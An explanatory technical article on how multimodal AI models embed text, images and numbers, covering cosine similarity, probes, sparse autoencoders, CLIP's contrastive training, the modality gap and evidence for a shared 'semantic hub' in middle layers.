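# Shared internal representations of text, images and numbers in AI models

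## How text, images and numbers become vectors

AI models that accept several kinds of input, called modalities, first convert each input into vectors, which are ordered lists of numbers. Common modalities include text, images, audio and numerical series. The vectors a model computes for the same content in two modalities are sometimes similar, or play the same role in the model's later computation. People describe either case as a "shared" representation, so the term can mean quite different things.

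A person recognizes the same quantity in a photograph of three dogs, the phrase "three dogs" and the numeral 3, but a model receives them as three inputs with nothing visibly in common.

### From words, digits and pixels to vectors

The phrase enters the model as tokens, which are pieces of text from a fixed vocabulary. An English token averages about four characters, according to the rule of thumb in *The Life of a Token* (2026), so "three dogs" typically makes two. Each token has a number in the vocabulary, and a language model's only input is a sequence of these integers (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, 2025). The model uses each integer to look up a row of values, learned in training, in a table. That row is the token's embedding. More broadly, an embedding is the vector by which a model represents one item, whether a word, a sentence or a picture.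 In Gemma 4, a family of models whose parameters anyone can download, the table has 262,000 rows, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026). The largest version's table contains 1.41 billion parameters, or roughly 5,400 numbers per token.

The numeral 3 has its own integer and its own row. Nothing in that integer connects it with the one for "three", so the model has to learn any connection in training. A longer number starts out as one vector or several, depending on the model. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) gives the example of 347, which is one token in Meta's Llama 3 and three in Gemma 2. Two of Anthropic's Claude models seem to group digits in threes, judging by token counts that *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026) collected in September 2026.

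The photograph has no vocabulary in which to look up vectors, so the model computes them from pixels. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) describes the usual procedure. The model cuts the picture into a grid of square patches, lists the pixel values of each patch, multiplies the list by a learned matrix and adds a vector that marks the patch's position. Gemma 4 uses patches of 16 by 16 pixels, so with three colour values per pixel each patch starts as 768 numbers. The patch vectors then pass through an encoder, a network that turns an item into an embedding or a series of vectors. The image encoder in the larger Gemma 4 models has 27 layers and represents each patch with 1,152 numbers.

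In Google DeepMind's example, the model divides an image of 96 by 192 pixels into 72 patches, then pools each three-by-three block of encoder outputs into one vector, leaving eight vectors for the language model. Ordinary photographs produce more. Meta's Muse Glimmer divides an image of 448 by 448 pixels into 1,024 patches and passes on 256 vectors, according to *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026). A typical vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and produces text, has a connecting module that converts the image vectors to the length its language model uses. The language model then processes the image and text vectors as one sequence, as *Reading Images Like Texts* (2025) describes.

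The image encoder is optional. Google DeepMind left it out of the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4, which feeds patches of 48 by 48 pixels into the language model through a single matrix multiplication. This step uses 35 million parameters and replaces a 550-million-parameter encoder, so the language model's own layers have to interpret the image.

One token in the phrase gives the number three. Each patch of the photograph shows only a small part of the scene, such as an ear or some grass, so the model has to compute the count from many patches, if it represents the count at all.

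### Layers and activations

Once inside the language model, the vectors from the photograph, the phrase and the numeral all go through the same layers. These models are transformers, and a transformer layer updates each vector $x$ in two steps, which *Beyond Token Stacking* (2026) writes in essentially this form:

$$x' = x + \text{Attention}(\text{Norm}(x)), \qquad x'' = x' + \text{FFN}(\text{Norm}(x'))$$

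Norm rescales the vector. Attention brings in information from other positions, so the vector for "dogs" can include information from "three". The feed-forward network (FFN) processes each position separately. The layer adds both results to the existing vector, so each position holds a running sum, which researchers call the residual stream.

An activation is the vector a model holds at a given layer and position while it processes an input. At each layer, Google DeepMind's small picture has eight activations, the phrase has two and the numeral has one. To get a single vector for the picture, someone has to choose a layer and a way to combine the activations. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (Xing, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares emotions in stories and in pictures. It uses activations from about two-thirds of the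 way through each model, averaged over all image positions for a picture and over the tokens from position 50 onward for a story. A different layer or average might have given different results.

### Cosine similarity

The usual way to compare two vectors is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

The top line multiplies the vectors component by component and adds up the products, and the bottom line multiplies their lengths. Suppose the photograph has the vector (3, 4), the phrase "three dogs" has (8, 6) and the phrase "tax return" has (−4, 3). For the photograph and "three dogs", the products add up to 24 + 24 = 48 and the lengths are 5 and 10, so the cosine is 48/50 = 0.96. For the photograph and "tax return", the sum is −12 + 12 = 0, so the cosine is 0 and the vectors are at a right angle. The lengths of the vectors don't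 affect the cosine, so halving the "three dogs" vector to (4, 3) would still give 0.96.

Real activations have thousands of components, and two random directions in such a space almost always have a cosine very near 0. A cosine of 0.2, which looks small in a two-dimensional drawing, can therefore be well above chance.

### Four senses of "shared"

A claim that a model shares a representation between the photograph and the phrase can mean any of the following.

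- The vectors lie close. In the same coordinates, the photograph and the phrase have a high cosine. OpenAI trained the paired image and text encoders of CLIP to produce this.
- The items stand in the same relations. Pictures of dogs lie nearer to pictures of cats than to pictures of cars, and the words "dog", "cat" and "car" show the same pattern, whatever coordinates each set uses. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis, a conjecture that separately trained models arrive at the same structure, concerns sharing of this kind.
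- The same features respond. A feature is a direction in activation space that tends to be active when a particular concept is present, and here one feature is active for both the photograph and the phrase.
- The same intervention works. A change to the activations that makes the model answer "four" has that effect whether the dogs came in as pixels or as words.

The relations among text vectors can match those among image vectors perfectly, even when no text vector is close to its matching image vector. In the table below, rotating the three text vectors by 90 degrees gives the image vectors.

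| Item | Text vector | Image vector | Cosine between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 |
| cat | (0.8, 0.6) | (−0.6, 0.8) | 0 |
| car | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | 0 |

The text vectors for dog and cat have a cosine of 0.8, those for cat and car 0.6, and those for dog and car 0. The image vectors have the same three cosines, but they are rotated 90 degrees from the text vectors. Each word is therefore at a right angle to its own picture, and the word "car" has the same vector as the picture of the dog. Someone who knew the rotation could undo it and match each word to its picture. In practice, researchers have to estimate the rotation from pairs they already know correspond.

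Even if each word's vector has a high cosine with the vector of its picture, the words may not be related to each other in the same way as the pictures. Suppose the words "dog", "cat" and "car" have the vectors (10, 1), (10, 0.8) and (10, −1), and pictures of a dog, a cat and a car have the vectors (10, 1), (10, −1) and (10, 0.8). Each word has a cosine of at least 0.98 with its own picture because the first component is much larger than the second. But the word closest to "dog" is "cat", while the picture closest to the dog is the car.

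Two networks can produce the same outputs even if their hidden vectors are arranged differently. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, studied networks simple enough to solve exactly, in which a first matrix $W_1$ turns an input into a hidden vector and a second matrix $W_2$ turns the hidden vector into the output. For any invertible matrix $Q$, replacing $W_1$ by $QW_1$ and $W_2$ by $W_2Q^{-1}$ leaves the output unchanged. A rotation preserves the distances and angles between hidden vectors, but a $Q$ that stretches the space unevenly generally changes them. Braun, Grant and Saxe were able to choose weights for which the hidden vectors traced the outline of an elephant while the network still solved its task. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) extends the point to nonlinear networks.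 Conversely, networks with identical hidden vectors give different outputs if $W_2$ differs.

*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) disputes that last claim. In its experiments, as the similarity of two representations approached its maximum, the probability that they supported nearly equal accuracy approached 1, although representations with low similarity often performed equally well too. The two results seem to use different definitions of function. Braun and colleagues mean the output a network computes, while the later work measures how well a predictor can do from a given representation. The first definition is the relevant one for interventions, because a change to an activation affects the output through the weights that come after it.

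Matching relations between items do not show which features respond, either. Many internal organisations can produce the same distances between items, as *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) argues for both brains and artificial networks. None of the four kinds of sharing guarantees another, so each needs its own test.

### Probes, sparse autoencoders and steering vectors

A probe is a simple predictor, often just a weighted sum of a vector's components, that researchers train to read some property from a model's vectors. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) trained probes to predict remainders after division from GPT-2's embeddings of whole numbers below 1,000. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect agreement, the probes scored 99.4 for division by 2 and 99.9 for division by 10, but −3.5 for division by 3. A high score shows that the embeddings contain the information,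 but not that the model uses it. For example, some of Braun and colleagues' networks carry irrelevant parts of the input into the hidden vector, and the output weights then cancel them. A probe could read those parts from the hidden vector even though they have no effect on the network's answers.

A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions drawn from a large learned set, $x \approx \sum_i z_i w_i$, where most of the strengths $z_i$ are zero. Researchers don't have to name a property in advance. They label each direction afterward by looking at which inputs make it active. Anthropic used this method to find a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, and its *Golden Gate Claude* describes such features as active for relevant text or images. The method can show that one feature responds to two formats, but a failure to find one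 is harder to interpret. Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Concept, Different Directions*, trained separate autoencoders on image and text embeddings and matched features that tended to be active together. The image and text features for baseball had a correlation of 0.67 but pointed in clearly different directions, with a cosine of 0.58. The researchers also proved, under simplifying assumptions, that a single autoencoder with enough capacity does best by giving two such directions separate entries. It would then list baseball twice, and a reader could conclude that the model has no common concept.

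A steering vector tests cause. Researchers add it to the activations while the model runs and see whether the output changes in the intended way. Xing and colleagues used the rule

$$h \leftarrow h + s\,\bar{\rho}\,v$$

where $h$ is an activation, $v$ a vector of length 1 for an emotion, $\bar{\rho}$ the average length of activations at that layer and $s$ the chosen strength. Success shows that the direction can change the output. Whether the model normally relies on it is a separate question, so the researchers also removed the directions for all six of their emotions, and this damaged recognition far more than removing random ones.

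Their results show that representations in working models can be shared in one sense but not in another. Within each of three vision-language models, the text vector and the image vector for the same emotion had a cosine of only 0.15 to 0.31. The relations between emotions were more similar across text and images. A rotation fitted on five emotions raised the cosine for the sixth to between 0.29 and 0.53 with three of the four image collections, though the fourth, a set of real faces, gave much weaker results. When the researchers added the text vectors to the activations of face photographs, the models' reading of the faces shifted about as it did with vectors made from images. The tests covered only six emotions, but they show that a low cosine does not prove that nothing carries over between text and images.

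A feature that responds in two formats may work poorly for changing what a model produces in them. Tarng, Goel and Kauvar (2025), in *Visual Features Across Modalities*, found features in Claude models that are active for eyes in prose, in faces made of keyboard characters and in drawing code. Features tied to producing a word worked better for altering the drawings than features tied to recognising the thing. Anthropic presents this as preliminary work.

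### Why the differences bear on safety

Developers often inspect models, correct them and generate data with them in only one format. A probe that detects dangerous requests in typed text may or may not respond to a photograph of the same request. Google DeepMind tested Gemma 4's safety with text and image inputs and reports few violations with either. These tests measure outputs, so they don't show whether one internal safeguard accounts for both results.

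According to *SAVERA* (2026), Pach and colleagues showed that changing sparse features in an image encoder can alter what a vision-language model writes. Typed text never passes through that encoder, so a correction made there cannot affect the model's answer to a text-only question. A correction in the model's later layers might, if text and images share what is corrected.

Generated training data can lose content without anyone noticing. A developer who doesn't have enough photographs might generate pictures from the vector of a sentence and train another system on them. If the vector for "three dogs" represents dogs but doesn't record how many there are, the pictures will look fine but show the wrong number.

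## Training image and text encoders to share one space

Developers can directly train an image encoder and a text encoder to give a picture and its caption similar vectors. Both encoders then map into a joint embedding space, a single vector space for several modalities. OpenAI's CLIP, released in January 2021, made the approach popular. OpenAI trained it on 400 million images with captions from the internet, so nobody had to label what the images showed. Other developers have since reused parts of CLIP. The image generator Stable Diffusion, for example, uses its text encoder to process prompts.

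### Contrastive training step by step

CLIP is trained with a contrastive loss, which compares each image's own caption with the captions of other images. One training step on a batch of $N$ image–caption pairs goes as follows.

1. The image encoder turns each image into a vector, and the text encoder turns each caption into a vector with the same number of components. The training program scales all of these vectors to length 1.
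2. The program computes the cosine similarity $a_{ij}$ between every image $i$ and every caption $j$. This gives a table with $N$ rows and $N$ columns. The true pairs lie on the diagonal, and every other cell counts as a mismatch.
3. The program divides each similarity by the temperature $\tau$, a positive number that sets how much small differences matter. It then converts each row into probabilities that add up to 1, and does the same for each column.
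4. The loss is low when the true partners have high probabilities. The program changes the weights of both encoders slightly to reduce the loss, then moves on to the next batch.

Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026), in *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*, average the loss over the two directions:

$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{a_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{a_{ij}/\tau}} + \log\frac{e^{a_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{a_{ji}/\tau}}\right]$$

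The first fraction is the probability of the right caption given the image, and the second is the probability of the right image given the caption. Some papers, including *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (Yi, Douady and Chen, 2025), add the losses for the two directions instead of averaging them. That doubles the loss but doesn't change which vectors minimise it.

Take a batch of two pairs with these similarities and a temperature of 0.1:

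| | Caption 1 | Caption 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Image 2 | 0.15 | 0.25 |

Dividing the first row by 0.1 gives 3 and 1, so the probability of caption 1 for image 1 is $e^3/(e^3+e^1) = 0.88$. Its negative logarithm is 0.13. For image 2 the numbers are 1.5 and 2.5, so the probability of the right caption is 0.73 and its negative logarithm is 0.31. The image-to-caption loss is the average, 0.22. The caption-to-image loss uses the columns, which are 3 and 1.5 for caption 1 and 1 and 2.5 for caption 2. Both give a probability of 0.82 for the right image and a loss of 0.20. The total loss is the average of 0.22 and 0.20, or about 0.21.

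CLIP learns its temperature along with its other parameters. According to Mager and colleagues, the temperature starts at 0.07 and falls to 0.01 during training. At 0.01, a lead of 0.1 is ten times the temperature, so the similarities in the table would give a loss of only about 0.00001, even though neither image has a cosine above 0.30 with its own caption.

Google's SigLIP, a later model of the same type, uses a different loss. It scores each image–caption combination separately as a match or a mismatch, so the probabilities in a row don't have to add up to 1.

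### Search and classification with written labels

After training, a user can search a photo collection with a sentence. The image encoder processes each photograph once, and the user stores the resulting vectors. A query such as "three dogs" then requires only one pass through the text encoder and a comparison with the stored vectors. Searching for captions with a photograph works the same way.

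The same comparison can classify images into any categories the user can describe. To sort photographs into dogs, cats and cars, the user writes "a photo of a dog", "a photo of a cat" and "a photo of a car", encodes the three phrases and gives each photograph the label with the highest cosine similarity to it. Researchers call this zero-shot classification because the user doesn't supply any labelled training images.

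The wording of the labels can affect the result, though. In *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?*, Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues (2026) show a picture of a dog that CLIP classifies correctly when the labels are "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a frog". When the labels are "photograph of the dog" and "photograph of the frog", CLIP classifies it as a frog. They report that changing the template can reduce such models' accuracy by more than 6%.

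### What the loss rewards

The loss depends on how much higher the right partner's similarity is than the others, so adding the same amount to every similarity in the table wouldn't change it. If all four numbers rose by 0.5, the true pairs would have cosines of 0.80 and 0.75, but the softmax probabilities would stay the same because the extra factor $e^{0.5/\tau}$ appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels.

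The loss is lowest when each image is at exactly the same point as its caption and the pairs are well spread out, but Chowers and colleagues point out that many other arrangements come very close. Once each item is clearly nearest to its own partner, both the loss and the gradient that drives further training are nearly zero. Contrastive training also does little to make the encoders represent details that don't help distinguish the pairs in a batch. If no other caption in the batch mentions dogs, the encoders can match a photograph to the caption "three dogs" without representing the number.

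The text vectors could even lie in a different region from the image vectors without affecting an image's choice of caption. Suppose someone adds the same vector $c$ to every text embedding $t_j$. The score of caption $j$ for an image $x$ becomes

$$x\cdot(t_j+c) = x\cdot t_j + x\cdot c.$$

The term $x\cdot c$ is the same for every caption, so it doesn't change their order, however large $c$ is.

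Rescaling the shifted vectors to length 1 can change the order, because it divides each score by a different length, $\|t_j+c\|$. For example, suppose the image is (0.6, 0.8) and the two captions are (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 1). The captions score 0.96 and 0.80. Adding $c$ = (1, 0) to both captions raises the scores to 1.56 and 1.40, so the first caption still ranks first. After rescaling, the scores are 0.82 and 0.99, and the second caption ranks first. The order doesn't change if $t_j\cdot c$ is the same for every caption, because all the shifted captions have the same length.

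The shift can, however, change a caption's ranking of images, because it changes the score of image $x_i$ by $x_i\cdot c$, which can differ between images.

Mixed collections of texts and images cause a further problem. If $\mu_T$ and $\mu_I$ are the means of the text and image vectors, then for a text query $q$, the mean contributes $q\cdot\mu_T$ to the score of every text and $q\cdot\mu_I$ to the score of every image. In a collection of only images, this contribution is the same for every item and doesn't affect the order. In a mixed collection, the difference $q\cdot(\mu_T-\mu_I)$ can put all the texts ahead of all the images. For example, the query "three dogs" might have a cosine of 0.30 with the right photograph, 0.10 with a wrong one and 0.50 with several irrelevant sentences. A search of the images would find the right photograph, but a search of the whole collection would return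 the sentences first.

### The modality gap

CLIP's text and image vectors do lie in separate regions. Weixin Liang and colleagues described this separation in 2022 and called it the modality gap. Most researchers measure it as the distance between the mean image vector and the mean text vector:

$$\|\mu_I-\mu_T\|, \qquad \mu_I=\frac1N\sum_i x_i,\quad \mu_T=\frac1N\sum_i t_i$$

For vectors of length 1, this distance is at most 2. Mager and colleagues measured 0.88 in a CLIP model they had trained further on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with captions. A linear classifier correctly classified 99.98% of the vectors as coming from an image or a caption, using the vector alone. Yi and colleagues prefer to measure the angle between the two means.

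Sharma and Saxena (2026), in *One Geometry, Different Outcomes*, measured the gap in 23 combinations of dataset and encoder, using several versions of CLIP and SigLIP. A single direction accounted for 94.4% to 99.9% of the squared distance between the image and text means. With both means shifted to zero, the distributions of image and text vectors still differed in 21 of the 23 combinations.

Each set of vectors is also bunched in a narrow cone. *On the Cone Effect and Modality Gap in Medical Vision–Language Embeddings* (Restrepo, Martins and colleagues, 2026) measured this by the length of the mean vector, which is near 0 if the directions are evenly spread and 1 if they are all the same. CLIP's vectors for chest X-rays scored 0.970, compared with 0.691 for a set of everyday photographs. Some of this bunching is expected because X-rays look much more alike than everyday photographs.

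### Explanations for the gap

Liang and colleagues traced the gap to the encoders' state before training. An encoder with random weights already maps its inputs into a narrow cone, and each encoder has a different cone. Contrastive training then fails to bring the cones together.

Chowers and colleagues worked out why training might leave the cones apart. The gradient pulls each vector toward its partner and pushes it away from the others. When the vectors form two tight, distant clusters, the push is stronger for those nearest the other cluster and the pull is stronger for those farthest from it, so both clusters flatten in the direction of the gap. The pushes and pulls in that direction then cancel out if the softmax probabilities add up to 1 over columns as well as rows. Training lines up the pairs in all other directions and leaves the gap unchanged. Over 50 random initialisations of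 CLIP, the researchers found that the distance between the clusters was much larger than the distances within them, roughly as their explanation assumes. In the small example they checked, the condition on the probabilities held only approximately, and only late in training.

A gap can also form between encoders that start out identical. Mager and colleagues trained two encoders with the same initial weights on handwritten digits, giving each a differently rotated, cropped or noisy version of the same digit. There was no gap at the start, but with a temperature of 0.01 one quickly appeared, reaching a distance of 0.75, and a linear classifier could tell the two encoders' vectors apart every time. At a temperature of 0.09 the distance was only 0.07, and at higher temperatures the classifier did no better than chance.

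Their explanation depends on mistakes that the encoders can't avoid. Suppose an image has a cosine similarity of 0.20 with its own caption and 0.25 with a wrong one. At a temperature of 0.01, the loss is about 5.0. If the two similarities move to 0.22 and 0.23, the wrong caption still scores higher, but the loss drops to about 1.3. Training can therefore reduce the loss by bringing all the similarities closer together, for example by gathering the captions in a tight cluster at some distance from the image. This argument applies to the softmax loss, so it doesn't directly explain the gap in SigLIP, which uses a different loss.

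Simon Schrodi and colleagues proposed in 2025 that the gap arises because captions contain less information than their images. "A dog on a beach" fits thousands of photographs, so its vector can't coincide with all of theirs. The digit experiment had no such imbalance, so short captions can't be the only cause. They may still contribute, because when a caption fits several images in a batch, the model can't avoid some ranking mistakes, which are the ones that matter in the argument by Mager and colleagues.

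Yi and colleagues attribute the gap between image and text vectors to dimension collapse, in which the vectors of each modality use only some of the available dimensions. They prove that minimizing the loss would leave no gap if the encoders could place vectors anywhere on the sphere, and that restricting the vectors to narrow cones doesn't by itself change this. But if images and texts are confined to two different hyperplanes, the gap at the lowest loss is the smallest angle between the hyperplanes. They also found unused dimensions in CLIP's embeddings of COCO. Chowers and colleagues reply that dimension collapse is neither necessary nor sufficient for a gap. In their small simulations, a gap remains even though the vectors started out equally spread in every direction.

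These two results are partly compatible. Yi and colleagues describe the solution with the lowest loss, while Chowers and colleagues describe the one training reaches, which can be a different solution with almost the same loss. The experiments show several ways to produce a gap, but not how much each contributes to the gap in CLIP itself.

### Whether closing the gap helps

Early attempts to close the gap gave conflicting results. Chowers and colleagues moved the text vectors toward or away from the image vectors. A larger gap improved classification of ImageNet photos slightly, but caption retrieval on COCO was best with the gap unchanged.

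Sharma and Saxena argue that researchers were using the same name for different operations and judging them by different tasks. They compared four operations on CLIP and SigLIP embeddings. The table shows the changes in three scores: classification accuracy in percentage points, average recall when using an image to search only texts or a text to search only images, and NDCG@10 when searching a mix of images and texts. NDCG@10 rates the top ten results from 0 to 1, with more credit for relevant items near the top.

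| Operation | Classification | Retrieval from one modality | Mixed retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract each modality's average position along the gap direction | −2.06 | −0.069 | +0.132 |
| Delete the gap direction from every vector | −2.13 | −0.071 | +0.135 |
| Delete the gap direction, then rescale to length 1 | −9.14 | −0.143 | +0.122 |
| Subtract each modality's whole mean, then rescale to length 1 | +2.47 | −0.014 | +0.169 |

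The first two operations left gaps of almost identical size, and all four helped in mixed collections. But the effect on classification ranged from a gain of 2.47 points to a loss of 9.14 points.

In the classification test, the first operation subtracted a constant vector $c$ from each image embedding and left the label embeddings unchanged. This changes an image's score with label $j$ by $-c\cdot t_j$, which differs between labels and so favours some over others. The operation changed 27% of the predictions but lowered accuracy by only 2.06 percentage points, because 7.82% of the images went from right to wrong and 5.76% went from wrong to right.

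Rescaling caused much of the drop in retrieval performance. After the gap direction is removed, the remaining vectors have different lengths, and rescaling them all to length 1 changes the order of the results, as in the example with two captions above. Average recall fell from 0.851 to 0.707. A correction that Sharma and Saxena calculated from the geometry of the vectors raised it to 0.844. A fixed correction raised it almost as much, to 0.841, so the calculation was more useful for explaining the loss than for repairing it.

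Sorting by modality can be severe in mixed collections. In the larger of the two mixed tests, which used images and captions from COCO and Flickr30k, the unchanged embeddings had an NDCG@10 of 0.0002. Deleting the gap direction raised it to 0.216, whereas deleting random directions made no difference. The test was harsh because only the partner in the other modality counted as relevant, so a very similar caption earned nothing. On MixBench, where text queries search a mixture of images, texts and documents containing both, the unchanged embeddings scored 0.454. Deleting the gap direction raised the score to 0.661, and subtracting the whole means raised it to 0.689.

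Sharma and Saxena also predicted the effects for a version of CLIP with a different architecture before measuring them. They got the direction right for 10 of 12 effects, but ranked all the operations correctly in only one of three tasks. The account is therefore better for predicting whether an operation helps than how much it helps.

Chowers and colleagues found a way to close the gap without changing which caption ranks first for an image. They take the vector between the image and text means, remove any part that lies along the differences between the texts, and shift the texts by what is left. In their tests, this didn't change accuracy on classification or on questions about images. It also made the results more stable when they added random noise to the embeddings or stored them at lower precision.

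The geometry explains the added stability. If noise $\varepsilon$ moves a text vector from $t$ to $t+\varepsilon$, its squared distance from an image $x$ becomes

$$\|x-t\|^2 - 2(x-t)\cdot\varepsilon + \|\varepsilon\|^2.$$

The middle term tends to be larger when $x$ and $t$ are farther apart. A gap therefore amplifies the noise but doesn't help in choosing between texts. Rephrasing a text doesn't produce the kind of noise the proof assumes, but closing the gap still improved accuracy on rephrased answers.

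Restrepo and colleagues tested a gradual shift on four medical and four general datasets. They trained a linear predictor on the combined image and text vectors for tasks such as detecting diabetic eye disease from retinal photographs and patient data. Partly closing the gap improved predictions on all the datasets. Closing it completely sometimes gave slightly worse predictions than partly closing it, mainly when medical models processed retinal photographs. The researchers suspect that closing the gap completely removes information specific to one modality. This is uncertain because subtracting a constant loses no information by itself, and a linear predictor can normally compensate for it. The rescaling after each shift, or the way the predictor was trained, could also explain the differences.

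Developers can also reduce the gap during training. Mager and colleagues changed the loss so that some of the mismatches compare an image with another image, or a caption with another caption. If all the captions now drift away from all the images, the mismatches within a modality score higher than the true pairs and the loss goes up. The researchers trained CLIP further on COCO in several ways:

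| Training | Distance between means | Right caption first (%) | ImageNet accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard loss, low temperature | 0.88 | 75.8 | 51.9 |
| Mixed comparisons, ratio 0.01 | 0.12 | 75.8 | 54.0 |
| Mixed comparisons, ratio 0.5 | 0.05 | 75.2 | 46.3 |
| Standard loss, temperature raised to 0.70 | 0.02 | 49.7 | 15.5 |

A small share of mixed comparisons removed most of the gap, kept retrieval at the same level and improved classification. Raising the temperature closed the gap further but ruined both retrieval and classification, so a small gap doesn't prove that an embedding space is good. At high temperatures the loss depends less on wrong matches that score nearly as high as the right one, so the encoders probably learn fewer of the fine distinctions that retrieval needs.

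In *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision–Language Embeddings*, Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to find features that respond only to images or only to text. Removing those features nearly eliminated the gap between image and text embeddings without harming retrieval.

### Embedding models for audio, video and documents

By 2026, developers had extended joint embedding spaces well beyond pairs of images and captions. Google's Gemini Embedding 2, which is based on the company's Gemini architecture, maps text, images, video, audio and documents into one space. Choi and Duerig (2026), in *Gemini Embedding 2*, announced a public preview on 10 March. *Building with Gemini Embedding 2* (Löber, Loher and colleagues, 2026) describes the model's general release in late April, with support for over 100 languages. According to Google DeepMind's product page,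 *Gemini Embedding 2*, a user can combine several modalities in one input, such as a photograph and a sentence about it, and doesn't need a separate embedding model for each.

According to Google Cloud's documentation, *Gemini Embedding 2*, the model produces vectors with 3,072 components. Users can ask for shorter vectors to save storage. Google trained the model with Matryoshka Representation Learning, which is meant to keep the shorter vectors accurate. Users can also name a task, such as searching for code, to get embeddings suited to it. The same item can therefore have different vectors for different tasks, so any comparison between modalities has to keep the task instructions fixed.

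In *Gemini Embedding 2* (2026), Google reports that its own model performs strongly against competing models from Amazon and Voyage. The paper's main chart covers searches from text to images, from images to text and from text to video, as well as document and multilingual text retrieval. Voyage hadn't published a multilingual text score for its multimodal model, so Google used the score of Voyage's text model in that comparison.

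Each search in that chart looks for one kind of result, so the scores don't show how well the model ranks images against texts in a single list. That matters because users may want to store all five kinds of data together in a shared space. Sharma and Saxena measured only models with separate image and text encoders, and they caution that their account doesn't extend directly to models that process modalities jointly. A company that wants to search recordings, slides and reports at once would need to test whether the top result is the most relevant item overall or only the most relevant one in the same format as the query.

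Some developers still build embedding models for text alone. The search company Perplexity released two in late February 2026, and The Decoder reports that they are designed to use little memory.

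## Where images and text meet inside a language model

CLIP's training rewards its encoders for placing a picture near its caption. Most vision-language models instead learn to predict the next token, so any resemblance between their activations for a photograph and for a sentence about it is a by-product. The degree of resemblance and the layers where it appears depend partly on how the developer combined images and text in the model.

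### Adapters and native multimodal models

In one common design, a developer connects an existing image encoder to an existing language model with a small module called an adapter or projector. LLaVA, a family of openly available models, is a well-known example. *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (Kravets, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains several models of this type. Given a photograph of a dog on a beach, the image encoder produces a vector for each patch of the image, and the adapter multiplies every vector by the same learned matrix. The language model then processes the resulting vectors together with the user's question.

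Kravets and colleagues kept the encoder and the language model fixed and trained only the matrix, first on 595,000 images with captions and then on another 665,000 examples. The usual loss for this training compares the model's text with the correct text. The language model's layers had learned from text alone, so the matrix had to turn each patch vector into something those layers could already use. Many developers then train the language model too, which lets its layers adapt to images.

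In the other design, used for Meta's Chameleon and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence's Emu3, the developer trains a single model on text and images from the start. A component called a VQ-GAN replaces each small area of an image with the number of the closest entry in a learned list of visual patterns. The photograph of the dog on the beach becomes about a thousand integers, followed by a marker for the end of the image. The model looks up an embedding for each integer, as it does for words. It learns to predict the next token, whether it represents text or part of an image, so it can also produce images. The entries in the list describe local appearance, so the model's own layers have to recognize the dog, whereas a CLIP-type encoder does much of that recognition before the language model starts.

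Some models don't fit either description neatly. Janus and VILA-U, for example, can generate images, but their developers started from a finished language model. *The Narrow Gate* (Serra, Ortu et al., 2024) compares six models, including these two, and calls only Chameleon and Emu3 "native".

### The Semantic Hub Hypothesis

*The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a model's middle layers represent the same content in similar ways, whatever its input format. The name comes from a neuroscience theory that one region of the brain combines information from sight, hearing and the other senses. Under this hypothesis, a model's early layers convert each format into a common representation, the middle layers process it, and the last layers convert the result into the required output.

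Suppose $x$ is a photograph, $y$ is its caption and $u$ is the caption of some other photograph. If $h^\ell$ is the activation at layer $\ell$, the hypothesis predicts

$$\cos\big(h^\ell(x),h^\ell(y)\big) > \cos\big(h^\ell(x),h^\ell(u)\big).$$

To test this, Wu and colleagues averaged the cosine over matching pairs at each layer and subtracted the average over mismatched pairs. With 1,000 images and captions from COCO, matching pairs were more similar than mismatched ones in both LLaVA-7B (an adapter model) and Chameleon-7B (a native one). But mismatched captions usually describe a quite different scene, so a model could pass this test by representing only a picture's general topic.

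The same pattern appeared for 5,260 English sentences and their Chinese translations, for sums written in digits and in words, and for sound recordings and their labels. It also appeared for sentences paired with a logical notation that records who did what to whom. A sentence and its notation share words, which could explain the similarity, so the researchers swapped the two names in the notation, making the buyer the seller. The correct notation was still closer to the sentence than the swapped one. BLOOM, the oldest model they tested, did little better than chance on this harder comparison.

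A second test uses the logit lens, a method for reading words from a model's intermediate layers. Normally a model multiplies only its final activation by an output table $O$ to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same table earlier:

$$p^\ell = \text{softmax}(O\,h^\ell).$$

When Llama 3 processed Chinese text, the English translation of the next word scored higher than the Chinese word itself from about layer 17 to layer 31. Baichuan-2, a model trained mainly on Chinese, showed the reverse when it processed English. Wu and colleagues also gave LLaVA plain red, green, blue and black pictures. In some middle layers, slightly more than 20% of the image patches were closest to the token for the colour's name, which is far above chance in a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens.

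To test whether models use these common representations, the researchers changed them. They showed Chameleon an image with two colours and replaced the activations at the patches of one colour with the output vector for a new colour word minus the one for the old colour word. They then asked the model which two colours were in the image. An answer counted as correct only if it named both the new colour and the unchanged one, because a model that merely repeated the inserted word could get the second colour wrong. In the best case, more than 80% of the answers were correct. The test covered only 48 combinations of four colours, because Chameleon couldn't reliably recognise others.

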